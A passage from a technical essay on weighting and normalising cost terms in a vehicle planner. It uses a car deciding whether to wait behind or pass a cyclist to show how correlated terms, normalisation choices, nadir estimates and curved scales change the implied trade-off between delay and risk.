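| Delay and risk gap | 12.3 | 7 | 9 | B |
| Delay alone | 12 | 4 | 0 | C |

Deleting either risk term alone doesn't change what the car does, so a designer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither had any influence. But deleting both makes the car pass fast, so correlated terms need to be tested by removing them together as well as separately.

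Double counting also raises the effective weight on whatever the two terms share. When each risk term has a weight of 60,000, the car passes slowly with both terms but fast with only one. In this scene, a designer who adds the gap for fairness also nearly doubles the weight on risk.

The same thing can happen because an objective has many components of one kind. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index of 166 equally weighted indicators. Of these, 57 concern the environment, so the environment gets 34% of the weight.

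Putting all the components on the same scale does not remove the effect. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administrative work, all with the same variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. The covariance shares are then 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others. The imbalance is larger in squared correlations, which are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publishing.

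*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) corrects the weights by multiplying them by the inverse of the matrix of correlations between components. For the dean, this cuts the weights on teaching and administration to about 59% of the weight on publications, and all three components then correlate equally with the total. But their covariance shares are unequal, at 46% for publications and 27% for each of the others. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated.

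The correction is hard to use in a planner. With three options and four components, the correlation matrix has no inverse, so the method needs more options than the example has. Paruolo and colleagues also found that giving each component a chosen influence can require negative weights, and a negative weight on risk would reward the car for endangering people.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that one of the terms is redundant. Mean risk and the risk gap are correlated when the vehicle is behind this cyclist, but they could diverge at the next junction. If the occupant and the cyclist faced the same high risk, for example, mean risk would be high and the gap would be zero. Measuring the correlation in a full vehicle planner therefore requires many scenes.

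### Safety terms that rarely vary

A safety term may be the same for every option in ordinary traffic and then jump when one option leads to a crash. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 decisions, and in each one the options' delays differ by up to 12 seconds. Delay has a weight of 1. A collision term has a weight of 50 and equals 1 for an option that would hit someone and 0 otherwise. No option would hit anyone in the first 999 decisions, but in the last one, passing fast would hit a cyclist.

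Weight multiplied by range averages 12 for delay and 0.05 for collisions, so delay appears 240 times as influential. Deleting the collision term changes one choice in 1,000. Delay therefore dominates under the removal test, which counts how many choices change when a term is deleted, and this correctly describes how the planner usually chooses. But in the one choice that changes, the collision term keeps the car from hitting the cyclist, and the test counts that choice the same as one that saves a second.

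A designer can measure dominance separately in the scenes where the safety term varies. In the dangerous scene, collisions outweigh delay by 50 to 12, and the car does not pass fast. It also helps to record how much worse each changed choice would have been. A small test may miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 decisions would leave out the dangerous one about nine times in ten.

nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, scores at-fault collisions outside its weighted sum. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that it adds up weighted scores for time to collision, progress, speed limits and comfort, then multiplies the result by separate scores, including one for avoiding at-fault collisions. On a benchmark of 1,118 scenarios, the three planners they compared had average collision scores between 97.4 and 98.9 out of 100, and average progress scores between 84.6 and 92.0.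 These collision averages hardly distinguish the planners, but one serious at-fault collision can reduce the score for a whole scenario to zero.

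## Methods of normalisation and the weights each requires

Normalisation removes the differences in scale that let delay decide the car's choice when every raw weight was 1. The linear methods all subtract a constant a from a component f and divide the result by a positive normaliser s:

$$g = \frac{f - a}{s}$$

They differ only in how they set a and s.

### Converting the weights

Let v be the normalised weight, the number that multiplies g in the sum. Multiplying out gives

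$$v\,\frac{f - a}{s} = \frac{v}{s}\,f - \frac{v\,a}{s}$$

The last part is a constant and drops out. A normalised weight v is therefore equivalent to a raw weight of v/s, and a raw weight w is equivalent to a normalised weight of ws. For delay and mean risk, the exchange rate in seconds per unit of risk is

$$k = \frac{w_r}{w_d} = \frac{v_r}{v_d} \times \frac{s_d}{s_r}$$

If the normalised weights are equal, k is delay's normaliser divided by risk's. A designer who chooses a linear normalisation and then weights the terms equally is therefore choosing exchange rates between them, whether or not they think of it that way.

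Software can also apply the rule in reverse, rescaling the weights and leaving the components unchanged. *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two approaches have almost the same effect in algorithms that search for many Pareto-optimal options at once.

Linear methods also preserve relative distances. B's delay is a third of the way from C's to A's in seconds, and it stays a third of the way after any linear normalisation. In *Goal Inversion in Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, Mukhametzyanov (2025) uses this property to decide how to reverse a component for which higher is better. Negating the normalised value, subtracting it from 1, or reflecting it within its own range all give a weighted sum with the same relative gaps between options. Taking the reciprocal changes those gaps because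 it is nonlinear.

The conversion is valid only if a and s are the same for every option being compared. If software recalculates them for each new list of options, the same normalised weights represent different exchange rates between the terms each time.

### Common units and fixed reference values

The most direct method is to convert every component to a common unit, usually money. Here a is 0 and s is the amount of the component that is worth one dollar, so the designer needs a price for each component. Suppose they price an hour of delay at $20 and the greatest possible harm to one person at $10 million. Then s is 180 seconds for delay. A mean risk of 1 covers two people and is priced at $20 million, so s is 0.00000005 for mean risk. The exchange rate is 180 / 0.00000005, or 3.6 billion seconds per unit of mean risk. The totals are about $60 for waiting, $400 for passing slowly and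 $1,200 for passing fast, so the car waits.

This method fails when nobody can justify a price. The difference between an occupant's risk and a cyclist's has no market price, and the shoppers Baron questioned valued an hour very differently depending on how he asked.

A designer without prices can divide each component by a fixed reference value R, such as a target or a limit:

$$g = \frac{f}{R}$$

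The reference value has to come from outside the options being compared. A designer might use the most they would tolerate, such as 30 seconds of delay and a mean risk of 0.0001. Equal normalised weights then imply an exchange rate of 300,000 seconds per unit of risk, and the car passes slowly. If the designer tightens the risk limit to 0.00005, the rate doubles to 600,000 and the car waits. Reference values need as much care as weights, because changing either one changes the exchange rate.

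Mausser's *Normalization in Multi-Objective Optimization* applies the method to investment portfolios. A portfolio's variance may be about 0.01 and its trading cost about 10,000, so two equally important components need raw weights that differ by a factor of a million. Mausser calculates each weight by dividing the component's priority by its ideal value. When no one has supplied an ideal value and the software has only minutes to respond, he suggests using the component's value for the portfolio the client already holds. This fails if the client holds nothing, because the value is then usually zero.

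Mausser wants competing components of equal importance to end up at about the same percentage of their ideals. Dividing each component by its ideal does not guarantee this. When the total is minimised, an option at 1.0 and 2.5 times the two ideals (total 3.5) beats an option at 1.8 times both (total 3.6).

A fixed normaliser can also leave the exchange rates unchanged. *HEMO* (2026) tests algorithms on scheduling problems in which each operation can run on several machines. It adds up each operation's longest processing time and divides all the components by the total. Since every component has the same normaliser, s_d/s_r is 1. The division brings large and small problems to a similar scale.

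### Dividing by the largest or smallest value

If the designer has a list of options but no outside reference value, they can divide by the component's largest value in the list:

$$g = \frac{f}{|f_{\max}|}$$

Dividing a term by its maximum gives a result that never exceeds 1. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, note that the maximum may also be an engineer's estimate and must not be zero.

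A less obvious weakness of dividing by the maximum is that the result depends on where the component's zero lies. With delays of 12, 4 and 0 seconds, the normalisers are 12 and 0.00006, the exchange rate is 200,000 and the car passes slowly. If the designer instead records total travel time, which is 600 seconds longer for every option, delay's normaliser becomes 612, the rate rises to 10.2 million and the car waits, even though the differences in time between the options are unchanged. The method is safer when zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for risk, than when it depends on which part of the journey the designer counts.

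Marler and Arora also describe dividing by the smallest value, which expresses a component as a multiple of its best level. Delay in the example cannot be normalised this way because its smallest value is zero. Total travel time can, but the normalisers are then 600 seconds for time and 0.000003 for risk, which imply a rate of 200 million seconds per unit of risk. That is a thousand times the rate implied by dividing delay by its maximum.

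### Min-max normalisation and the nadir point

Min-max normalisation avoids the problem of the zero by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range:

$$g = \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Adding 600 seconds to every option changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Marler and Arora call this transformation the most robust of those they compare, whatever the component's original range.

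Min-max normalisation fails when the range is zero, although the designer can then drop the component. A very small range causes more trouble. If the delays span only a tenth of a second, min-max normalisation stretches that tenth to run from 0 to 1, and equal weights make it count as much as the whole range of risk. This is why Monat prefers fixed scales. Some algorithms impose a minimum instead. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) analyses one in which the values used as upper limits must reach a positive threshold set by the user.

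The designer also has to decide which options to include when finding the highest value of each component. The utopia point lists the best value of each component, usually from different options. For delay and mean risk in the example, it is 0 seconds and 0.000003, which no single option achieves. The nadir point lists the worst value of each component among only the Pareto-optimal options, here 12 seconds and 0.00006. If the car could also stop for 40 seconds at a mean risk of 0.000005, the maximum delay would be 40 seconds, but the nadir delay would still be 12 seconds, because waiting behind the cyclist is both quicker and safer than stopping. Using the nadir as the upper limit keeps such options from widening the range.

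Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* that, with two components, the nadir can be found from just the best option on each. Waiting has the lowest mean risk, so its delay is the nadir for delay. A Pareto-optimal option with a longer delay would need a lower mean risk than waiting, and no option has one. By the same argument, the option with the shortest delay gives the nadir for risk. If several options tie for best on a component, the designer has to use one that is Pareto-optimal.

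This shortcut can fail with three components. Suppose the example also includes greatest harm and a fourth option, in which the car squeezes past the cyclist within its own lane. Squeezing past has a delay of 2 seconds, a mean risk of 0.00008 because contact is more likely, and a greatest harm of 0.5 because the impact would be milder. If the objective includes only delay and mean risk, squeezing past does not count towards the nadir, because passing fast is better on both. Once the objective includes greatest harm, no option beats squeezing past, because passing fast could do more harm and the other two options take longer. The nadir for mean risk therefore rises from 0.00006 to 0.00008, although risk is defined and measured as before. As *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) explains, each value in the nadir depends on all the components, because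 they jointly determine which options are Pareto-optimal.

Squeezing past is not the best option on any component, so optimising one component at a time would never find it. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states more generally that, with more than two components, single-component optimisations are not enough to compute the nadir. A planner with a few hundred candidates can compare them all to find the nadir. When the options are too numerous to list, or vary continuously, the designer would need the complete set of Pareto-optimal options, but finding that set is often the reason for normalising.

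### Estimating the nadir

Because of this difficulty, algorithms generally use approximations, as *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026) notes. A common one is the pay-off table, which finds the best option for each component, evaluates those options on every component, and uses the worst value for each component as its upper limit. *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (2025) uses this method in a controller and calls the result a "practical" nadir.

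*A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) warns that the table can give a value too low or too high. With the squeeze option in the list, the table still gives 0.00006 as the upper limit for mean risk, which is too low. The limit can be too high when options tie. If stopping for 40 seconds had the same greatest harm as waiting, software might enter stopping in the table as the best option on harm, and the limit for delay would become 40 seconds.

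*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) states that normalising with the table places every Pareto-optimal option between 0 and 1 on each component. This is true for two components but not always for three. In the three-component case, the normalised risk of squeezing past would be about 1.35. A value above 1 does no harm in a weighted sum, but the wrong limit changes the exchange rate between components. With equal weights on delay and mean risk, the exchange rate is about 210,500 seconds per unit of risk using the table and about 155,800 using the true nadir.

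Other estimates need less computation. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), which learns weights from comparisons between pairs of explanations, describes using either the highest value seen so far in training or the higher of the two values in the latest pair as the limit. Both limits change during training, so the meaning of a normalised weight changes too. RDocumentation describes averaging a component over many random configurations and treating the average as the nadir. The scales then match only at the start of the search, and RDocumentation recommends avoiding this method whenever possible.

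Even a nadir known exactly may be an odd basis for a decision. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* points out that the extremes of the Pareto-optimal set are of little interest to someone looking for one good option, unless some components matter more than others. In the car example, the risk of the fast pass sets the scale for the other two options even if the designer would never allow the fast pass.

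### Standardisation

Standardisation uses every option in the reference set. It subtracts the component's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$g = \frac{f - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{sd}(f)}$$

A term can be normalised by converting it to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations an option lies above or below the average. This requires no upper limit, so the designer can estimate the average and standard deviation from a representative sample. The method fails if the standard deviation is zero.

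Standardisation can also give great influence to a component that has the same value for nearly all options. Suppose 100 options have evenly spaced delays, and one carries a serious risk while the other 99 carry none. The standard deviation of delay is about 29% of its range, and that of risk is about 10%. With equal weights, standardisation makes risk count nearly three times as much relative to delay as min-max normalisation does. A designer might welcome this for a rare danger, but standardisation would increase the influence of a rare and trivial discomfort by the same factor.

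*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a weighted combination of z-scores is the only admissible way to combine preferences. It bases this on a theory of measurement in which only differences between preferences have meaning. Even if the theory is correct, it does not tell a planner which option to choose, because the exchange rate remains open until somebody sets the weights. By the conversion rule, a weighted sum of min-max values gives the same ranking as a weighted sum of z-scores once the weights are adjusted.

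### Equal weights behind the cyclist

For delay and mean risk in the three-option example, a normalised weight of 1 on each component gives these totals:

| Method | Delay's normaliser (seconds) | Risk's normaliser | Implied seconds per unit of risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | 12 | 0.00006 | 200,000 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Min-max | 12 | 0.000057 | 210,500 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
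| Standardisation | 4.99 | 0.0000239 | 209,000 | 0.30 | −0.59 | 0.28 |

Under min-max normalisation, B's total is 4/12 for delay plus 0.000017/0.000057 for risk. All three methods select B, since B wins at any exchange rate between 100,000 and about 470,600 and their rates lie well inside that interval. Mukhametzyanov also discusses dividing by the sum of a component's values, which gives every component the same mean. Here that implies an exchange rate of about 193,000 seconds per unit of risk, which also selects B.

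This agreement is partly luck. Both components come close to zero at their best, so the maximum and the range of each are almost the same. Both also have two options with fairly similar values and one far off, so their standard deviations are in nearly the same proportion as their ranges. Recording total travel time would alone have made division by the maximum give a different result from the other two methods.

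The weights needed to produce a given exchange rate depend on the normalisation method. The swing-weighting answers of 100 for risk and 50 for delay implied a rate of about 421,000 seconds of delay per unit of risk. To reproduce that rate, the weight on risk must be 2 times the weight on delay under min-max normalisation, about 2.02 times under standardisation and about 2.11 times under division by the maximum. The min-max figure is exactly the ratio of the two answers because swing weights are weights on full ranges. Applying swing weights to components divided by their maximums therefore introduces an error, though only about 5% in this case.

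### What normalisation makes easier

After min-max normalisation, a term's weight equals its raw weight multiplied by its range, which is the measure of dominance used earlier. A designer can therefore see roughly how much influence each term has without looking up its range.

Normalisation also makes suitable weights easier to find. Suppose the weights on delay and mean risk add up to 1, and the designer tries every weight on risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With raw components, the car passes fast at every step up to 0.9 and waits at 1. It never passes slowly, because that requires a weight on delay between about 2 and 10 millionths. Under min-max normalisation, the car passes slowly when the weight on risk is between about 0.32 and 0.69, so the designer finds this option at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. *Multi-objective Optimization* therefore recommends normalising when trying out a large set of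 weights.

He et al. show that normalisation can help or harm an evolutionary algorithm that splits a problem into many smaller ones with different weights. On a test problem with three components on different scales, the algorithm spread its solutions evenly across the Pareto-optimal set with normalisation, but crowded many of them into one corner without it. On another problem, whose components already had similar ranges, normalisation made the results worse. The nadir estimates were poor early in the search, so the algorithm rescaled the components wrongly, searched in the wrong places and then estimated the nadir even less accurately.

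If the designer converts the weights exactly, the normalised objective is the same function as before, apart from a constant, and is no easier to minimise. Normalising helps numerically only with settings that assume a particular scale, such as a solver's stopping tolerance. For example, raw weights of 0.000005 on delay and 1 on mean risk imply 200,000 seconds per unit of risk and give totals of 0.000063, 0.00004 and 0.00006. A solver that stops when the next improvement is below 0.0001 would not move to B from either of the other options. Dividing by the maximums raises the totals to 1.05, 0.67 and 1, so the same solver would choose B.

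Learning the weights can cause a similar problem. A simple learning rule changes each weight in proportion to how much two options differ on that component. Comparing waiting with passing fast would then move the raw weight on delay about 210,500 times as far as the weight on risk. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* normalises its components because its rule for updating weights is sensitive to the components' scale.

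Designers still need to check the result after normalising. Marler and Arora conclude that weights which seem satisfactory in advance may still lead to an unacceptable solution, so the designer may have to solve the problem again with new ones. They add, citing earlier work, that the weights would have to vary with the values of the components to reproduce a person's preferences accurately. With constant weights, the hundredth second of delay counts exactly as much as the first, and no linear normalisation changes that. A later paper, *Function-transformation methods for multi-objective optimization* (2005), treats the normalisation methods simply as different ways of restricting a component's values. This seems right, because a restriction on values contains no information about what anyone wants.

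### Whether equal weights are neutral

Mukhametzyanov regards normalisation as necessary but says that it inevitably gives some data priority, because each component gets its own scale. Designers nonetheless often weight the normalised components equally, on the grounds that this favours none of them.

In the example, equal weights after min-max normalisation give waiting and passing fast the same total, 1.00. The objective therefore treats the whole 12 seconds as worth the whole difference in risk. Equal weights misstate the preferences of any designer who is not indifferent between those two options. If an hour is worth $20, the rate of 210,500 seconds per unit of mean risk prices the greatest possible harm to one person at about $585. Few people would set that price explicitly, but two weights of 0.5 have the same effect and look fair. To match the earlier price of $10 million, risk would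 need a normalised weight about 17,100 times that of delay.

Defenders of equal weights can reply that every weighted sum contains some exchange rate and the designer needs a starting point. Equal raw weights implied one second per unit of mean risk, which is far worse. If the normalisers are stated with the default, anyone can also calculate the implied rates, object to them and change the weights. For example, a critic who thinks the car should wait can work out that risk's share has to be above 0.69.

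This is a good defence of equal weights as a first setting, but not of calling them neutral. It also depends on the designer publishing the normalisers, which does not always happen. An evolutionary algorithm described by He and colleagues normalised the components in its code, but the paper introducing it did not mention this. Other researchers often tested it without normalisation, and it often performed worse than other algorithms on problems with badly scaled components. In another case, a small difference between two implementations of the same normalisation method changed performance greatly. For a planner, the designer would need to publish each normaliser, the set of options or data behind it, and the resulting exchange rates in units that people can judge, such as seconds of delay per unit of risk.

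## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Publishing the normalisers and exchange rates lets other people work out which weights would make the car wait. But some options have no weights that would select them, and a linear normalisation will not change that.

### Normalisation leaves the reachable options unchanged

An option is reachable if some choice of non-negative weights gives it the lowest total. With delay and mean risk as the components, A, B and C are all reachable, each over its own interval of exchange rates. Halffmann, Boland and Ruzika (2022) use the term "weight space decomposition" for dividing the weights among options in this way. The decomposition does not necessarily assign weights to every Pareto-optimal option.

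A fixed linear normalisation with positive normalisers does not change which options a weighted sum can reach. Suppose option x has the lowest total under the raw weights w. If we normalise each component using its normaliser s and change its weight to ws, then by the conversion rule every option's total shifts by the same constant, so x still has the lowest total. Conversely, if normalised weights v select an option, the raw weights v/s select it too. Since every s is positive, neither conversion makes a weight negative.

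Normalisation changes which weights select each option, as the earlier sweep in steps of 0.1 showed for B. Whether an option "wins under most weights" therefore depends heavily on the normalisers.

The proof also assumes that the designer can use any non-negative weights. If the software accepts only weights between 0.1 and 10, the exchange rate with raw components is at most 100 seconds per unit of risk, so the car always passes fast. With min-max normalised components, the same limits leave all three options available.

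### Supported and unsupported options

On a chart with delay on the horizontal axis and mean risk on the vertical axis, each option is a point. Options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the bottom left, where the sums are lower, as far as it can go while still touching an option.

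An option is supported if, at some tilt, the line can touch it with no other option on the line's lower-left side. A Pareto-optimal option that the line cannot touch this way is unsupported. In the example, B is supported because it lies below the straight line from C to A.

Now replace B with B2, a late pass with a delay of 8 seconds and a mean risk of 4 in the table's units, or 0.00004. B2 is quicker than waiting and safer than passing fast, so it is Pareto-optimal. To be selected, it has to beat both of the others:

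- B2 beats C if 8 + 0.00004k < 0.00006k, so k > 400,000.
- B2 beats A if 8 + 0.00004k < 12 + 0.000003k, so k < 108,100 (rounded).

No exchange rate is both above 400,000 and below 108,100, so no weights select B2. It comes closest at about 210,500 seconds per unit of risk, where A and C tie, but its total is still 3.8 seconds higher than theirs. On the chart, the line from C to A passes through a mean risk of 2.2 at a delay of 8 seconds. A late pass with that delay would need a mean risk below 2.2 to be selected at some exchange rate, and B2's is 4.

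Weighted sums can miss efficient options when the set of attainable values is not convex, a general result that Bouyssou calls a "folk remark" of the field. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, Jakob and Blume (2014) normalise every component by its range before adding, and show that even then no weights can reach a stretch of the Pareto-optimal options.

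Dolatnezhadsomarin, Khorram and Yousefikhoshbakht (2024), in *New decision-making methods for ranking of non-dominated points for multi-objective optimization problems*, attribute the missed options partly to the ban on negative weights. Negative weights can select B2. With weights of −1 per second of delay and −200,000 per unit of mean risk, B2 has the lowest total at −16, compared with −12.6 for A and −12 for C. But this objective rewards delay and risk, so an even slower and riskier pass would score better than B2.

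### When unsupported options arise

Williams and Cai cite a theorem that convex problems have no unsupported options. If the components are convex functions and any blend of two allowed options is also allowed, each Pareto-optimal option optimises the weighted sum for some set of non-negative weights. A list of three manoeuvres does not meet the second condition, because the car cannot carry out a blend of waiting and passing.

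Obstacles cause the same difficulty even when the path can vary continuously, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right may run into it. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) show this in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* with two obstacles and two components, the length of the path and its closeness to an obstacle. In their example, the weighted sum finds only a small part of the Pareto-optimal set, and they stress that tuning the weights more finely would not find the rest.

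The designer may lose nothing when a weighted sum cannot reach B2. Suppose the car meets this situation 300 times. If it waits 200 times and passes fast 100 times, its delay averages 8 seconds, the same as under B2, and its mean risk averages 2.2 instead of 4. Anyone who cares only about the totals should prefer this mixture. However, a planner with fixed weights does not produce it, because such a planner always waits or always passes fast unless the two options tie. A designer may also object to exposing 100 cyclists to the fast pass, whatever the average risk.

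Choosing B2 over both alternatives shows that the designer's exchange rate between time and risk is not constant. They accept the move from C to B2, which adds 4 seconds for each 0.00001 of mean risk removed, but refuse the move from B2 to A, which adds only about 1.1 seconds for the same reduction. This could be reasonable if, for example, the last few seconds of waiting are much worse than the first few, but expressing that preference in the weighted sum requires a different scale.

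### What a curved scale asserts

Squaring the min-max values before adding them makes B2 reachable:

| Option | Delay (min-max) | Risk (min-max) | Plain sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B2 | 0.667 | 0.649 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, B2 has the highest plain sum but the lowest sum of squares. If the weights add up to 1, B2 has the lowest weighted sum of squares whenever the weight on squared risk is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Squaring preserves the order of the options on each component, so the same options remain Pareto-optimal, but it moves B2 below the line from C to A.

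*Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design: Beyond the Weighted Sum* (2005) notes that the curvature of an objective affects which Pareto-optimal options it can reach. In the example, B2 becomes reachable only when the min-max values are raised to a power above about 1.66, so a power of 1.5 is not enough.

Each curve also determines how much further improvement is worth. If delay is squared, cutting it from 12 seconds to 8 is worth five times as much as cutting it from 4 to 0, so improvement matters less as the component gets better. That is plausible for delay, since a very short wait may hardly bother anyone. It is harder to defend for expected harm, because removing 0.00001 of expected harm prevents the same harm on average whether the risk was high or low. A designer may still want to penalise high risks more for the sake of fairness.

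A logarithm makes equal proportional changes count equally. Lowering mean risk from 6 to 3 counts the same as lowering it from 2 to 1, so each unit removed is worth more as the risk falls. With the original three options and delay left in seconds, taking the logarithm of mean risk makes B nearly unreachable, because the highest weight on risk that selects B is then only 16% above the lowest. Without the logarithm, it was almost five times the lowest. A logarithm is also undefined at zero, so it cannot be applied to C's delay, which is zero.

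A saturating curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so once a component is bad, making it worse adds little to its term. If the delay term is 1 − e^(−d/4), with d in seconds, cutting delay from 12 seconds to 8 lowers the term by 0.09, while cutting it from 4 to 0 lowers it by 0.63. If the risk term used this curve, a dangerous pass and a very dangerous one would score almost the same.

These claims reverse for a component where higher is better. For example, taking the logarithm of distance covered makes each extra metre worth less than the one before, which people often believe about benefits. A designer who copies a curve from a reward to a cost may therefore assert the opposite of what they intended.

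Once the scale is curved, a constant added to a component no longer cancels when options are compared. Squaring delay and mean risk in their own units makes B2 reachable. Replacing delay with total travel times of 612, 608 and 600 seconds before squaring makes B2 unreachable again, because squaring is almost linear over so narrow an interval. Squaring standardised values is worse, because they are negative for better-than-average options, so an unusually short delay would incur the same penalty as an unusually long one.

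### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

As the power rises, the largest value increasingly determines the total. Wilde and colleagues replace the sum with the largest weighted component. This weighted maximum can reach every Pareto-optimal option, given a small extra term to break ties. With equal weights on the min-max values, A and C score 1 and B2 scores 0.67, so B2 wins with the lowest score.

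Wilde and colleagues compared the weighted sum with the weighted maximum on a simulated three-lane road with one human-driven car, using four components and 200 random sets of weights. The sum produced 22 distinct trajectories and the maximum produced 29. The largest gap in the known Pareto-optimal set, after normalisation, was 0.52 with the sum and 0.28 with the maximum.

Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues ran a similar test in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), using 2,000 random sets of weights for a robot crossing a cluttered room. For path length and closeness to obstacles, the weighted sum found 15 distinct Pareto-optimal paths and the weighted maximum found 69. The share of the normalised space that these paths matched or beat rose much less, from 0.68 to 0.77, so many of the extra paths were probably close variants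 of one another. However, some of the extra paths ran between the obstacles, a route the weighted sum never found.

Using the maximum requires an even stronger assumption about value than squaring does. B2's largest min-max value is its delay, so cutting its mean risk from 4 to 1 would not improve its score, apart from the tie-break. Few designers would accept this when the risk is to a cyclist.

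A weighted maximum can also be much harder to optimise. Finding the best path through a network under a weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, an exact search took 1,048 seconds on average. Kalavadia and colleagues reduced this to 2.7 seconds with an approximate search whose results were about 1% worse. A planner that already has a list of candidate trajectories avoids the problem because it can calculate the maximum for each one. Limiting one component is another way to reach B2.

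### Why even weights give uneven trade-offs

Designers often try a series of evenly spaced weights to see what choices are available. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains why the results can bunch together even when every Pareto-optimal option is reachable. The weights set the slope of the lines along which the weighted sum is constant, and the best option is where one of these lines touches the Pareto-optimal curve at a point with the same slope. Equal steps in weight therefore do not produce equal steps along the curve.

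Suppose the car can choose any delay d between 0 and 12 seconds, and its min-max risk is (1 − d/12)². If v is the weight on risk and 1 − v the weight on delay, both after min-max normalisation, the total is

$$J = (1 - v)\,\frac{d}{12} + v\left(1 - \frac{d}{12}\right)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$1 - \frac{d}{12} = \frac{1 - v}{2v}$$

When v is below one third, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and the best choice is no delay at all. Steps of 0.1 give these results:

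| Weight on risk | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (seconds) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12 |

The first four weights all give the same choice, and then a single step adds 3 seconds of delay. Delays of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 seconds would take weights of about 0.33, 0.4, 0.5, 0.67 and 1. Normalisation still helps, because the same steps with raw components would give only the two extremes, as in the earlier sweep. But both min-max normalised components already run from 0 to 1, so the remaining unevenness comes from the shape of the curve.

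Trying more sets of weights does not necessarily fix this. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) warns that even dense sampling can give a skewed picture of the trade-offs when some components change sharply from one solution to another. Dense sampling also takes a lot of computation if the planner has to run a new search for each set of weights, as *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out.

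A gap in the results may mean that the options in it are unsupported, or that the designer hasn't tried the weights that would select them. With two components, the designer can find out which by testing the exchange rate at which the options on either side of the gap tie. A and C tie at about 210,500 seconds per unit of risk, each with a total of 12.6. If B is available, the test finds it because its total is lower, at 8.2. If B2 is available instead, its total is 16.4, so nothing beats A and C at that rate. In that case, no other weights would select an option between them, and the designer can stop searching.

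Finding unsupported options takes a different method. Das and Dennis later developed normal-boundary intersection, which spreads its results evenly whatever the components' relative scales. De Weck and Willcox caution in lecture notes that some of its results may not be Pareto-optimal, so the designer has to filter them. Kim and de Weck (2005) instead adjust the weights during the search and add constraints that direct it to unexplored regions, and their method found Pareto-optimal options that a weighted sum misses. Wilde and colleagues object that this method can get stuck when the Pareto-optimal set has gaps, and that it produces a collection of options but no weights the designer can tune to get a particular one.

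## When the normaliser depends on the options compared

A linear normalisation leaves the reachable options unchanged if its constants are fixed. If software calculates the constants from the options on the current list, adding or removing an option changes the exchange rate, even though the normalised weights do not change.

### An option that nobody would choose

Suppose the planner for the car behind the cyclist also considers option D, pulling out into the path of an oncoming vehicle. D has the same delay as passing fast (option C), 0 seconds, but its mean risk is 100 in the table's units, or 0.001, which is nearly seventeen times that of C. A designer who cares about risk at all would therefore never choose D.

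These are the totals for delay and mean risk under min-max normalisation, with a weight of 1 on each:

| Option | Delay | Risk without D | Total without D | Risk with D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B, pass slowly | 0.333 | 0.298 | 0.63 | 0.017 | 0.35 |
| C, pass fast | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.057 | 0.06 |
| D, pull out | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1.00 |

Adding D, a very dangerous option, makes the car less cautious. It now chooses C instead of B, although neither option has changed. D widens the range of mean risk from 0.000057 to 0.000997, which lowers the implied exchange rate from 210,500 to about 12,000 seconds per unit of risk. The car chooses B only when the rate is at least 100,000.

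With D included, the designer would have to raise risk's share of the normalised weight to between about 0.89 and 0.975 to keep B. Without D, B needs a share between about 0.32 and 0.69. These ranges don't overlap, so no single pair of normalised weights selects B in both cases.

An option much less risky than D would also change the choice. Adding any option with no delay and a mean risk above 12.3, about twice C's, makes the car pass fast. Adding a slow option has the opposite effect. If the planner adds a 40-second stop instead of D, the rate rises to about 702,000 and the car waits.

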